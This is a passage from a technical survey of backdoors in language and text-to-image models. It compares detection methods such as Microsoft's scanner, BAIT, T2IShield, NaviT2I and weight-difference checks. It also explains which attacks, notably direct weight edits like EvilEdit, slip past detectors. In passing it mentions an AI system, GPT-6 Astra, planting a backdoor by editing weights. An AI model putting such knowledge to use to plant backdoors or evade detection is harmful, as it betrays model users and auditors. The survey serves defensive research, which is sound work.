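An attack that works on one version of Stable Diffusion may fail on another. When Li and colleagues used the Rickrolling attack to replace dogs with cats, it succeeded 91% of the time on version 1.5, never on version 2.1 and 79% of the time on XL. The personalisation attack succeeded 100% of the time on version 1.5 and 50% of the time on XL. Some of these failures may come from the way Li and colleagues adapted older code to a new text encoder, and a determined attacker might fix them. Even so, they are a reason for caution about assuming that an attack that worked or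 failed on 2022 models will do the same on current ones.

### Is any one method both data-free and trigger-free?

Text-to-image models can be backdoored without data if a semantic trigger is allowed. EvilEdit, REDEditing and TWIST can all make an ordinary word such as "dog" activate the backdoor, and they use no pictures or captions from any dataset. SemBD extends this from single words to whole scenes but requires some training. By contrast, none of the attacks on language models planted a topic-dependent behaviour from the weights alone. The main reason is probably that the attacker's goal is simpler in image generators. To replace one concept with another, an edit only has to map the vector for one phrase to an output that the model already produces for a different phrase, whereas a slanted opinion has no such output to copy.

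If "trigger-free" means that the change is unconditional, none of these methods is both trigger-free and data-free. Silent Branding needs no condition but depends on poisoned images. The data-free edits are conditional because each computes the new weights from the vector of a particular word or scene.

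## How can a backdoor in a language model be detected?

A tester who suspects a backdoor in a language model can search for its trigger, search for the attacker's output, or compare the model's weights with those of the original. The two searches work fairly well when an explicit trigger produces a fixed sentence. They work much less well when the backdoor responds to a topic, or when the attacker edited the weights directly. Comparing weights can reveal a backdoor in those cases too, if the tester has a trustworthy copy of the original model.

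### Why trigger inversion is harder for text

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, searches for unusually small trigger patches in pictures. It can improve a patch step by step because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, and the gradient shows whether that change brings the pictures closer to the chosen class. It needs one search per class, so a digit classifier needs ten. If nine searches end with patches of 60 to 90 pixels and the search for "zero" ends with a patch of 9 pixels, the tester has good reason to suspect a planted shortcut to "zero".

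Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, give the corresponding objective for a text classifier, which the search tries to make small:

L(t) = average over x of −log P(target label | x with t added)

Here t is the candidate trigger, and x ranges over clean texts whose correct label is a different one. The trigger consists of tokens, and no token lies halfway between "kettle" and "kitten", so the tester can't change t slightly and see whether L falls. Detectors instead adjust the tokens' vectors, which can change gradually, and then look for real tokens that match the result, though sometimes none matches well.

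Two detectors of this kind still did reasonably well on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, the US research programme that Reese and colleagues reported on. Half of the classifiers had backdoors. The first detector flagged 81% of the backdoored classifiers and correctly passed 96% of the clean ones, while the second flagged 69% and passed 83%.

A model that writes text has no short list of labels, so the tester would have to guess the attacker's output as well as the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and a computer that tried a million per second would need about a billion years to test them all.

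Gradients narrow the search for a trigger less in language models than in image models. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the loss swings up and down during the search instead of settling. Khilar reports that gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge reached a recall of only about 0.16, about the same as sampling sentences at random.

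A search for triggers can also find words that no attacker planted. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes even a clean model towards calling a review positive. The paper recommends excluding words that are naturally associated with the suspected output. This makes sense when the trigger is a meaningless string, but it might exclude a semantic trigger such as a politician's name, which naturally affects what a model writes.

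### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching the whole vocabulary by first extracting text that the model has memorised. Their scanner requires the model's files, but the tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's output.

A chat model receives each message inside a fixed template, with markers that show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes before the user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, a backdoored model often writes something close to a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different token-sampling settings. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

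Next, the scanner finds fragments that recur in these texts, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins strings that overlap. It then passes on the strings from the largest group.

It then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and places each one in front of a few test prompts. Each candidate x receives a score:

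L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts, and a low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how strongly the tokens of the prompt draw on those of the candidate. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

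H = −Σ p log p

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is about 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence also lowers H, because it leaves the model almost no choice of next token. The divergence term falls as the candidate trigger makes the model less likely to give the answer it would have given without the trigger.

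Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes them all alike has probably activated a backdoor. The scanner raises an alarm if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert vulnerabilities into code, it instead raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

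The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights each. They made 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

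| Models | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor produces a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 detected (88%) |
| Backdoor produces vulnerable code | 6 | 5 detected (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | No false positives |

In three of the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the scanner selected fragments of the attacker's sentence over the trigger. In the other two, and in the one missed code model, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In one code model counted as a success, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

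Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The conditions also favoured extraction. Half of the training examples used to plant the backdoors contained the trigger, or about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed sentence, and a model is likely to memorise a string that appears this often. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens to plant a backdoor, and Paxton-Fear reportedly needed only ten examples. The scanner might extract much less from such models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

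Their claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal is only partly true. The last step used one test for fixed sentences and another for vulnerable code, and the scoring step weighted its terms differently. A tester looking for slanted product advice would have to devise another test.

In its announcement, Microsoft says the scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service, and that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers that developers plant to prove ownership of a model, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that also handle images. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

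### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. It assumes that once a backdoored model starts writing the attacker's sentence, it will finish it even without the trigger. Suppose the sentence is "Acme makes the best kettles". The tester asks different ordinary questions and makes each answer begin with "Acme". A clean model's continuation should depend on the question, while a backdoored model assigns a high probability to "makes the best kettles" every time.

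The tester doesn't know the target's first word, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting point. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it tries 32,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10²² possible triggers. If one starting point leads to the same sequence whatever the question, BAIT reports that sequence as the likely target.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises BAIT's original results on 153 models and six types of attack. BAIT's average area under the ROC curve was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

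BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It detected 92% of backdoors in one model family, 77% in another and 43% in a third, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for their scanner. On the smallest models it did not finish within 24 hours, probably because its running time grows with vocabulary size. It also often ranked another string above the true target, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked malicious.

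That comparison also has weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. BAIT's rates also correspond to 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7 models, although the paper lists totals of only 12, 12 and 6, so the count for BAIT may have included an extra model in each family. It is fair to conclude that BAIT can detect fixed outputs, but the 0.98 figure may not hold for other collections of models.

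*ConfGuard* looks for a similar sign while the model is in use. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples with the same target text and trains for three rounds, the model sees that text 3,000 times but each clean answer three times. It then writes the attacker's text with almost no uncertainty. In ordinary answers, the model's confidence drops occasionally because several continuations are plausible. The detector stops the model when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

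One way to detect a backdoor is to examine the probability of each token the model chooses. In most of its tests, this method caught nearly all the activated backdoors with few false alarms, including backdoors that responded to sentence structure or writing style. It needs only these probabilities, which some online services provide. But it works only after someone activates the backdoor, and it might also flag a clean model that is reciting a famous poem.

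### What remains to be found without a trigger phrase?

These methods look for traces that an attack may not leave. The table applies the scanner's steps to three attacks described earlier, based on analysis rather than testing.

| Step | Trigger word added by editing weights | Topic learned from poisoned examples | Edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract memorised examples | Probably nothing to extract | Slanted answers might appear | Nothing to extract |
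| Find recurring fragments | No fragments, but the tester could try every word | Perhaps the topic's name | No fragments |
| Score attention and entropy | Could work | Probably weak, because the answers vary | No trigger to score |
| Compare answers | Works if the output is fixed | Needs a test for slant | Works only if the tester asks about the fact |

The absence of poisoned data mainly affects the first two steps. A model that someone has edited directly never trained on poisoned text, so it has no such text to repeat. If the trigger is a single word, the tester can try words one by one instead of relying on extraction. Testing 32,000 words with three prompts each takes 96,000 short runs, which is feasible on one computer, though testing every phrase is not. This search might have found the word that GPT-6 Astra planted in a small news classifier by weight-space programming, if the tester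 had put it in the right place in the input.

A backdoor triggered by a topic is harder to detect, even when the attacker used poisoned examples. Putting a politician's name in front of a prompt also changes a clean model's answer, so a changed answer isn't evidence of a backdoor. The tester has to judge whether the new answer is slanted, and a slanted answer can be worded in many ways. This is also a problem for BAIT and ConfGuard, which look for one fixed text. Wen and colleagues found that BAIT can miss backdoors even when the output is fixed, since it did not flag their backdoors triggered by input length.

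An edited fact has no trigger phrase or poisoned examples. A tester could find an error like the one about the first person on the Moon by asking questions, but would need to guess its subject.

### Comparing a model with its original

With the original model, a tester can subtract the old weights from the new ones and examine the difference:

ΔW = W(new) − W(original)

If an uploaded model is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference from the original is a reason to reject it. GPT-6 Astra changed six weights in the digit classifier, and comparing the two files would have found all six. This check doesn't depend on the trigger, the attacker's output or any training data.

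Many people download models that someone has openly fine-tuned, so they expect the weights to differ from the original model's. Help Net Security reports advice from Microsoft that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanting a neuron usually involves large changes to a few weight vectors. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of a matrix's 4,096 rows by 1 unit, while an edit changes only one row, by 50 units. The sum of the squared changes is 4,096 for the fine-tuning and 2,500 for the edit. The edit has the smaller total, even though its largest change to a single row is 50 times as large.

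An edit made with a method such as ROME adds a rank-one matrix, so the whole change to a layer lies in a single direction. Such a change is suspicious but doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because legitimate fine-tuning with LoRA also restricts the change in each matrix to a few directions. However, LoRA usually changes many layers, while ROME changes one.

A backdoor planted by fine-tuning is harder to separate from the rest of the training. Khilar describes one detection method, E-PUR, which measures how far each word's vector has moved in BERT and adjusts for how common the word is. Trigger words scored 0.4353, while ordinary words scored below 0.1. E-PUR should work well against an attack that changes only one word's vector, but a topic used as a trigger has no single vector to examine.

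*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the weight difference into words by using the original model to find the tokens most closely associated with it. In 11 of 12 settings, one of the top ten tokens named the backdoor. This is promising for semantic triggers because, in principle, the list could name a topic as easily as a trigger word. The paper also shows that methods based on weights and methods based on the model's behaviour have different blind spots, so a tester should use both.

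The 2025 paper *Watch the Weights* also shows that detection can depend on having the original model. Its method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, finds the main directions of the difference, and checks whether an input activates one of them unusually strongly. This detected every attack on five backdoored models. Without the subtraction, the method still caught every attack on two of the models, but it caught only 45%, 43% and 7% on the other three while wrongly flagging about 10% of ordinary inputs. The paper suggests that variation left over from each model's random starting weights obscures the backdoor.

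The tester also has to trust the original model. If an attacker poisoned its training data, both versions contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. The tester also needs reliable records showing which original a model came from and that nobody has replaced that original. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare with, so this method can't be used on it.

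Microsoft found that AI agents can also spot unusual weight changes, including those in its Lazarus backdoor, when asked to look. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of Exabeam, told ITPro that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for this approach (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). Exabeam sells security products, but his objection is reasonable, because an agent that finds changes researchers made for an experiment might still miss those made by an attacker who expected an inspection.

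### Detecting an edited fact

A tester without the original model can still look for signs of editing in how a model answers. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether a classifier can tell edited facts from facts a model learned in its original training. The study edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods, including ROME, and tried 1,000 edits for each combination of model, method and dataset. It kept only the edits that still worked on reworded questions.

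The classifier receives the model's internal vector at the end of a question and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. Edits made with ROME were relatively easy to recognise because they gave the new answer an unusually high probability. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model might give "Paris" a much higher probability than it gives the correct locations of most other landmarks. Two methods that use a second network to compute the weight changes left subtler traces in the internal vectors.

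A tester who has no examples of edited facts to train the classifier on can create them by editing another version of the same base model. The study reports that the classifier still works when trained this way. It also needs relatively little training data.

The classifier checks one fact at a time, so it can detect tampering only if the tester checks a fact that was altered. It could check a hospital's list of 5,000 drug interactions, but not every fact a model has learned. A confident answer does not prove tampering, since models also give confident answers about facts that appear often in their training data. The study did not cover false facts planted by fine-tuning, and both models it tested are small and old by current standards.

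Wang and colleagues did not test their plan to detect their original attack on image classifiers with elastic weight consolidation. That attack penalises changes to important weights, so the changes should fall mostly on unimportant ones. A defender with the original network could check whether the changes are more concentrated there than in ordinary fine-tuning. However, developers who use this penalty for legitimate purposes would produce the same pattern.

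Without the original, the defender could only look for weights that ordinary inputs hardly use. That might reveal a backdoor like Lazarus, which occupies neurons that rarely activate. But a large model has many such neurons, and most are presumably harmless.

### Why test results can be misleading

The TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, ran competitions between detectors for several years. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the tester has a set of reference models. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out statistically. They describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew, although it requires much more computation.

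They are far more pessimistic about large language models, for which they describe traditional detection methods as obsolete and too resource-intensive to run. This is consistent with the success of trigger inversion in the competitions, because many of those used classifiers with a known set of outputs. They also found that detectors built for images often fail on text and need considerable work to be useful there. A detector's success on one type of model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

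Detection results can be misleading even within one type of model. Researchers test detectors on models they backdoor themselves, usually with training settings that plant the backdoor quickly and reliably, while a real attacker may care more about avoiding detection. To see whether this matters, Yan, Mo and colleagues backdoored text classifiers with the usual settings and with two alternatives. They compared the settings across 18 combinations of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors.

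In 12 of the 18, both alternatives were harder to detect than the usual settings. In the most extreme case, a detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, because it had been trained on backdoored models made with the usual settings and the new ones looked different. Even with the usual settings, one detector found 81% of the backdoored TrojAI classifiers but almost none of those trained on a set of film reviews.

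All these classifiers came from one small language model, and Yan, Mo and colleagues tested neither models that write free text nor backdoors made by editing weights. The numbers may not apply to current models, but the general problem does apply to Microsoft's scanner, because Bullwinkel and colleagues made almost all their backdoored models with one general procedure and did not try to make them hard to find.

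### How often would an alarm be right?

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. If a detector finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the clean models, about 1,000 of the roughly 1,009 models it flags will be clean.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
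| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. Even to show that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to scan about 30,000 clean models without a single false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 13.

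A second test can help. If it also finds 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, about 8 backdoored and 10 clean models would fail both tests. This assumes that the tests' errors are independent, but an accidental flaw that looks like a backdoor may well cause both to flag a clean model.

Some alarms are also much easier to check than others. Microsoft's scanner produces a candidate trigger, which a person can type into the model to see what happens. An unusual statistic in the weights doesn't provide a similar test, so an expert may need hours to rule out each false alarm.

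The right response to an alarm also depends on where the model came from. If one in ten copies from unknown accounts whose names resemble a well-known developer's had a backdoor, about 91% of the same detector's alarms about those copies would be correct.

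## How can a backdoor in a text-to-image model be detected?

A tester can examine more in a text-to-image model than in a language model. Besides the prompt and the finished picture, the tester can record which regions of the picture each word influences and how the picture changes over about 50 denoising steps. Detectors that use these records work well on backdoors that replace the whole picture with one the attacker chose. They work less well on edits that change a single concept and probably can't detect a change that affects every picture.

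### Checking prompts or checking the model

A detector can examine each prompt as it arrives and block the suspicious ones. This run-time check doesn't need to search for the trigger, because whoever activates the backdoor supplies it in the prompt, but it can't detect the backdoor before then.

A tester can examine the model itself before it is used. If the tester has a trustworthy original, comparing the weights reveals an edit, as with language models. Without one, the tester has to search for the trigger. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, consider this difficult because there are so many possible triggers and a text-to-image model consists of several networks. Most research has therefore focused on run-time checks.

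A tester can also use a run-time detector on a list of prompts before release. Zhai and colleagues' detector takes 1.24 seconds per prompt on a consumer graphics card, so testing 10,000 common words would take about three and a half hours, though testing every phrase would be impossible.

### Uniform attention across the prompt

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe their method, *T2IShield*, as the first detector of triggered prompts for text-to-image models, and later studies usually compare their results with it. It uses the cross-attention maps, which normally differ between words such as "dog" and "sofa". Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger can make the maps for all the words look alike. They suggest this happens because the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce the attacker's picture.

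The simpler of their two tests averages each word's map over the denoising steps and measures how far the maps lie from their common mean:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ the map for token i and M̄ the mean map. Suppose a picture has only two regions, and the maps for two words are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). F is then 0.57. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), F falls to 0.07, and the detector flags the prompt.

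The second test measures how the maps vary together and passes the result to a classifier. Wang and colleagues trained this classifier on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, so it depends on examples of known attacks. They report an F1 score of 88.9%, which combines the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger with the share of triggered prompts that were flagged. They tested only two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. VillanDiffusion makes the model draw a fixed picture.

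T2IShield can also locate the trigger. It splits a flagged prompt in half, generates a picture from one half, and checks whether it resembles the original picture. If not, it tries the other half. It then repeats the process with the half that matched, so a 16-word prompt takes four rounds. If neither half produces a similar picture, T2IShield treats the flag as a false alarm.

The uniform maps suggest that the trigger controls the whole image. Many backdoors don't have this effect. Lin and colleagues found distinct maps for one of them, EvilEdit's dog-to-cat swap. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore tracks how attention changes from step to step instead of relying on one average.

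### Masking one word at a time

Zhai and colleagues' detector, NaviT2I, looks for a word that has an unusually large effect on the activity inside the network. It works in five steps:

1. Make copies of the prompt, each with one word masked, skipping common words such as "the".
2. Run the original and each copy through the first denoising step only, and record the outputs of the network's layers.
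3. For each masked word, divide the change in these outputs by the change in the text encoder's vectors.
4. Divide the largest of these values by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter.
5. Flag the prompt if this score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts.

Suppose the values for six words are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0. The average without the top quarter is 1.05, so the score is 3.8. If the largest value were 1.4 instead of 4.0, the score would be only 1.3.

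One generation step can be enough to detect a backdoor because the prompt influences the image most in the early steps. When Zhai and colleagues switched between a triggered and an untriggered prompt during generation, the image followed the earlier prompt, even if that prompt had controlled fewer steps.

On eight versions of five attacks in Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviT2I had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.96, this time for prompts instead of models. The better of T2IShield's two tests averaged 0.78, and another method, UFID, averaged 0.69. UFID generates four pictures from slightly altered versions of the prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures look too similar. It needs only the finished pictures, but it took 33 seconds per prompt, compared with about 7.5 for T2IShield.

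The threshold in the last step is low enough that about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed it, if their scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes. A service with a million clean prompts a day would get about 115,000 false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce this number and miss few additional prompts for backdoors with very high scores, but it would miss more for EvilEdit. NaviT2I already had its lowest area, 0.86, on EvilEdit, and classified only 72% of prompts correctly in a test where guessing would get 50%.

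### Turning attention up and down

Instead of masking words, the detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* changes how strongly the network concentrates on particular words. Li and colleagues call it SET. It multiplies the cross-attention scores S by a factor λ before the network converts them into proportions:

R(λ) = softmax(λS) V

V holds the values for the words, and R is the layer's output. If two words have scores of 1 and 0, they normally receive 73% and 27% of the weight. With λ = 0.2 they receive 55% and 45%, and with λ = 10 the first word receives almost all of it.

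SET uses five factors between 0.2 and 20 and measures how much each one changes the outputs of selected layers during the first five denoising steps. A small network, trained on 1,000 clean prompts, learns the usual pattern of changes, and SET flags prompts whose changes differ too much from it. SET looks for unusual changes rather than only large ones because a trigger can make the text-to-image model more or less sensitive, depending on the attack. If each factor needs a separate run, those five runs and the unmodified run take 6 × 5 = 30 denoising steps.

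Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem that, for λ close to 1, the average change grows as

D(λ) ≈ Γ · (λ − 1)²

Clean and triggered prompts can then be distinguished on average if their values of Γ differ. The theorem assumes this difference and does not show that a backdoor causes it. SET also uses factors far from 1, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

Across five attacks, the area averaged 0.95. On IBA, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, SET's area was 0.93, compared with 0.55 for NaviT2I and 0.06 for T2IShield's second test. An area so far below 0.5 means that T2IShield's test detected a difference between triggered and clean prompts but nearly always ranked the triggered ones as less suspicious.

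SET still classified only 65% of the IBA prompts correctly. It ranked the prompts well, but the threshold it had learned from clean prompts was wrong. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no triggered prompts for correcting it, so accuracy is a better guide than ranking to how SET would perform in use.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. The average area was 0.95 with 1,000 clean training prompts, but 0.62 with 800 and 0.45 with 1,200. Using the first three denoising steps instead of five reduced the area to 0.42. Li and colleagues suggest that extra prompts make the range of normal behaviour too wide, but 200 more prompts of the same kind should not make a detector worse than guessing. The settings may happen to suit these tests, so SET needs testing on new models with the settings fixed in advance.

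### Sudden changes between denoising steps

The methods that look inside the network require access to the model's weights, which a company may refuse to share with an outside auditor. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose that the company instead share a log of the noise its model predicts at each denoising step. Their detector measures how much the prediction changes from one step to the next:

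TNCₜ = mean squared difference between ε̂ₜ and ε̂ₜ₋₁

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, and ε̂ₜ is the predicted noise at step t. On a clean prompt, the prediction usually changes smoothly from step to step, but it can jump when a trigger pushes the image towards the attacker's target.

The auditor first records the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of this measure at each step for 500 clean prompts. A new prompt is suspicious if, at any step,

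TNCₜ > μₜ + kₜ σₜ

The multiplier kₜ ranges from 2.5 at steps where the measure varies a lot to 6 where it is stable. With a fixed multiplier of 3, false alarms would add up over the steps. If the values were normal and independent, a clean prompt would exceed the limit 0.13% of the time at any one step, but about 4% of the time at least once in 30 steps.

The detector checks roughly the first 60% of the denoising process. Wang and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could act only after that by training one solely on the later steps, and it never worked. Their explanation is that the later steps only refine details.

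In tests on five attacks in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the area averaged 0.91 and the accuracy 86%, compared with 0.84 and 75% for NaviT2I. The largest difference was on a backdoor planted with DreamBooth, where the area was 0.81, compared with 0.66 for NaviT2I. The jumps in this model came in the middle and later steps, after the steps that NaviT2I checks, which may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, because the neurons in their DreamBooth model also responded more distinctly to the trigger as generation progressed.

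The check adds almost no computation, since the model predicts this noise anyway. Accuracy drops considerably unless the clean prompts are run with the same setting for how closely pictures follow the prompt. The auditor also has to trust that the company's log is complete and comes from the model it actually runs.

### Comparing the detectors

Lin and colleagues' benchmark, BackdoorDM, runs nine attacks and four defences in one framework. Two of the defences apply to text-to-image models: T2IShield and a method that slightly alters the words or characters of a prompt. The benchmark scores how much a defence weakens an attack, not how well it detects one. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, altering the prompt often prevents the backdoor from activating but does not reliably show which prompts contained a trigger.

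In the benchmark, planting the fixed-picture backdoor with VillanDiffusion took 29 hours, while EvilEdit took 17 seconds and needed no data. The table gives detection results for these two attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, taken from the studies that introduced NaviT2I, SET and the noise detector. A range covers results from more than one study or version of the attack.

| Detector | Denoising steps | Area for VillanDiffusion | Area for EvilEdit |
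|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, second test | 50 | 0.86–0.98 | 0.45–0.58 |
| UFID | 200 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.43–0.50 |
| NaviT2I | about 7 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.71–0.86 |
| SET | about 30 (estimate) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Noise consistency | no extra steps | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Every detector does well on the slow attack, but the two older detectors do no better than guessing on the quick one, which edits the weights directly. An attacker who uses the quick attack therefore saves effort and is harder to detect.

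The table doesn't show which of the three newer methods is best at detecting edits. In each study, the study's own method has a higher average than the older ones, but on EvilEdit the results for SET and the noise detector fall within the range for NaviT2I. Scores for older detectors also differ between studies. On BadT2I with a one-token trigger, T2IShield's second test scored 0.51 in one study and 0.62 in another, while Li and colleagues report 1.00 for BadT2I.

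The EvilEdit tests also have a problem with their controls. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, every triggered prompt contained the phrase "beautiful dog" or its plural, while none of the clean prompts mentioned dogs. A detector could score above 0.5 just by responding to dogs. Li and colleagues similarly compared prompts about beautiful cats with randomly chosen captions. Zhai and colleagues made a better comparison by using captions about cats for both groups, but the groups still differed in the word "beautiful". Running the same prompts through an unmodified model would show how much of each score comes from the backdoor.

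Few detection results exist for newer generators. T2IShield needs the cross-attention maps of a U-Net, so Zhai and colleagues could not apply it to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. On that model, NaviT2I's area under the curve was close to 1.00 for one version of Rickrolling and 0.83 for another. But *Backdoor Sentinel* reports that NaviT2I did no better than guessing against BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, where an adapted form of the noise method scored 0.83 and 0.92. On Stable Diffusion XL, the noise method's area for EvilEdit fell to 0.65.

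### Would a semantic trigger leave a trace?

IBA, which uses sentence structure as its trigger, is the closest published test of a trigger without an unusual word. SET was the only detector that ranked IBA's triggered prompts well. Zhai and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that responds to Bible-like prose, but it activated on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and on 16.3% of ordinary ones, so they could not meaningfully test detection on it.

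There are no results for these detectors on a backdoor that responds to a whole scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. T2IShield would probably flag it only if the attacker's picture made the attention maps uniform. NaviT2I might also miss it, because masking any part of the scene should switch the backdoor off, so several words would have a large effect and none would stand out. SET and the noise detector are more promising because they don't depend on a single word, but the trace they look for could be weak if the attacker's picture is close to what the prompt describes.

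A common word as the trigger can also make detection harder. NaviT2I, SET and the noise detector all set their baseline for normal behavior by running supposedly clean prompts through the suspect model. If the trigger is "dog" and some of these prompts mention dogs, that baseline will include some backdoored behavior.

### Would an edited concept leave a trace?

The EvilEdit results suggest that an edit to the cross-attention layers leaves a moderate trace. However, the triggers in the three detection studies were phrases such as "beautiful cat", so masking "beautiful" could restore the normal picture and reveal the edit. If "cat" alone is the trigger, masking it removes the subject of the picture, which greatly changes the output of a clean model too.

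An edit to the text encoder, like TWIST's, could leave even less trace. If the edited encoder turned "a dog on a red sofa" into exactly the vectors for "a cat on a red sofa", the unmodified denoising network would produce the same attention maps, noise predictions and response to scaling as it does for an ordinary cat prompt. A real edit only approximates those vectors, so some trace may remain, but none of these studies measured it.

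The finished picture would still show a cat. A tester could generate ten pictures for each of 1,000 common objects and have an image classifier check whether the requested object appears. At about seven seconds per picture, this would take around 20 hours on one consumer graphics card. Clean models and classifiers both make mistakes, so the tester should look for objects that the classifier fails to find in most of their ten pictures. This test would miss an edit that responds only to a phrase, or one that adds a brand without replacing the object.

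### Would an unconditional change leave a trace?

If a model adds a logo to pictures whatever the prompt, a detector has no unaffected prompts to compare with. The detectors that learn from the suspect model's own output would treat the logo as normal. T2IShield would have no trigger to find, and a small logo would probably not make the attention maps uniform.

As with other planted biases, the tester needs a clean version of the model for comparison. If the logo appears in 2% of the clean model's pictures and 10% of the suspect model's, about 140 pictures from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This test is quick if the tester knows which logo to count. Otherwise, the tester has to compare many features of the pictures, and some will differ by chance.

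## Can a backdoor be removed, and what protects people who download models?

Defenders can remove many backdoors without ruining the model. In published tests, the best methods cut average attack success rates from well over half to a few percent. But each method needs something that a person who downloads a model may not have, such as a clean copy of the original, the trigger, or knowledge of what the attacker wanted. So users also need protections that work even if nobody finds the backdoor.

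### Why further training may leave a backdoor in place

The obvious remedy is to train the model further on clean data. In one layer with a weight matrix W, a training step on a clean example changes the weights by

ΔW = −η · g hᵀ

where η is the step size, h is the vector the layer receives for that example, and g measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. Let k be the vector the layer receives when the trigger is present. The step changes the layer's output for k by

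ΔW k = −η · g (h · k)

If k is perpendicular to h, h · k is zero and the output for the trigger stays the same. If the model already answers the clean examples well, g is small and the weights barely change. In a real model the vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular, and changes in earlier layers also alter k, so a backdoor may still fade slowly.

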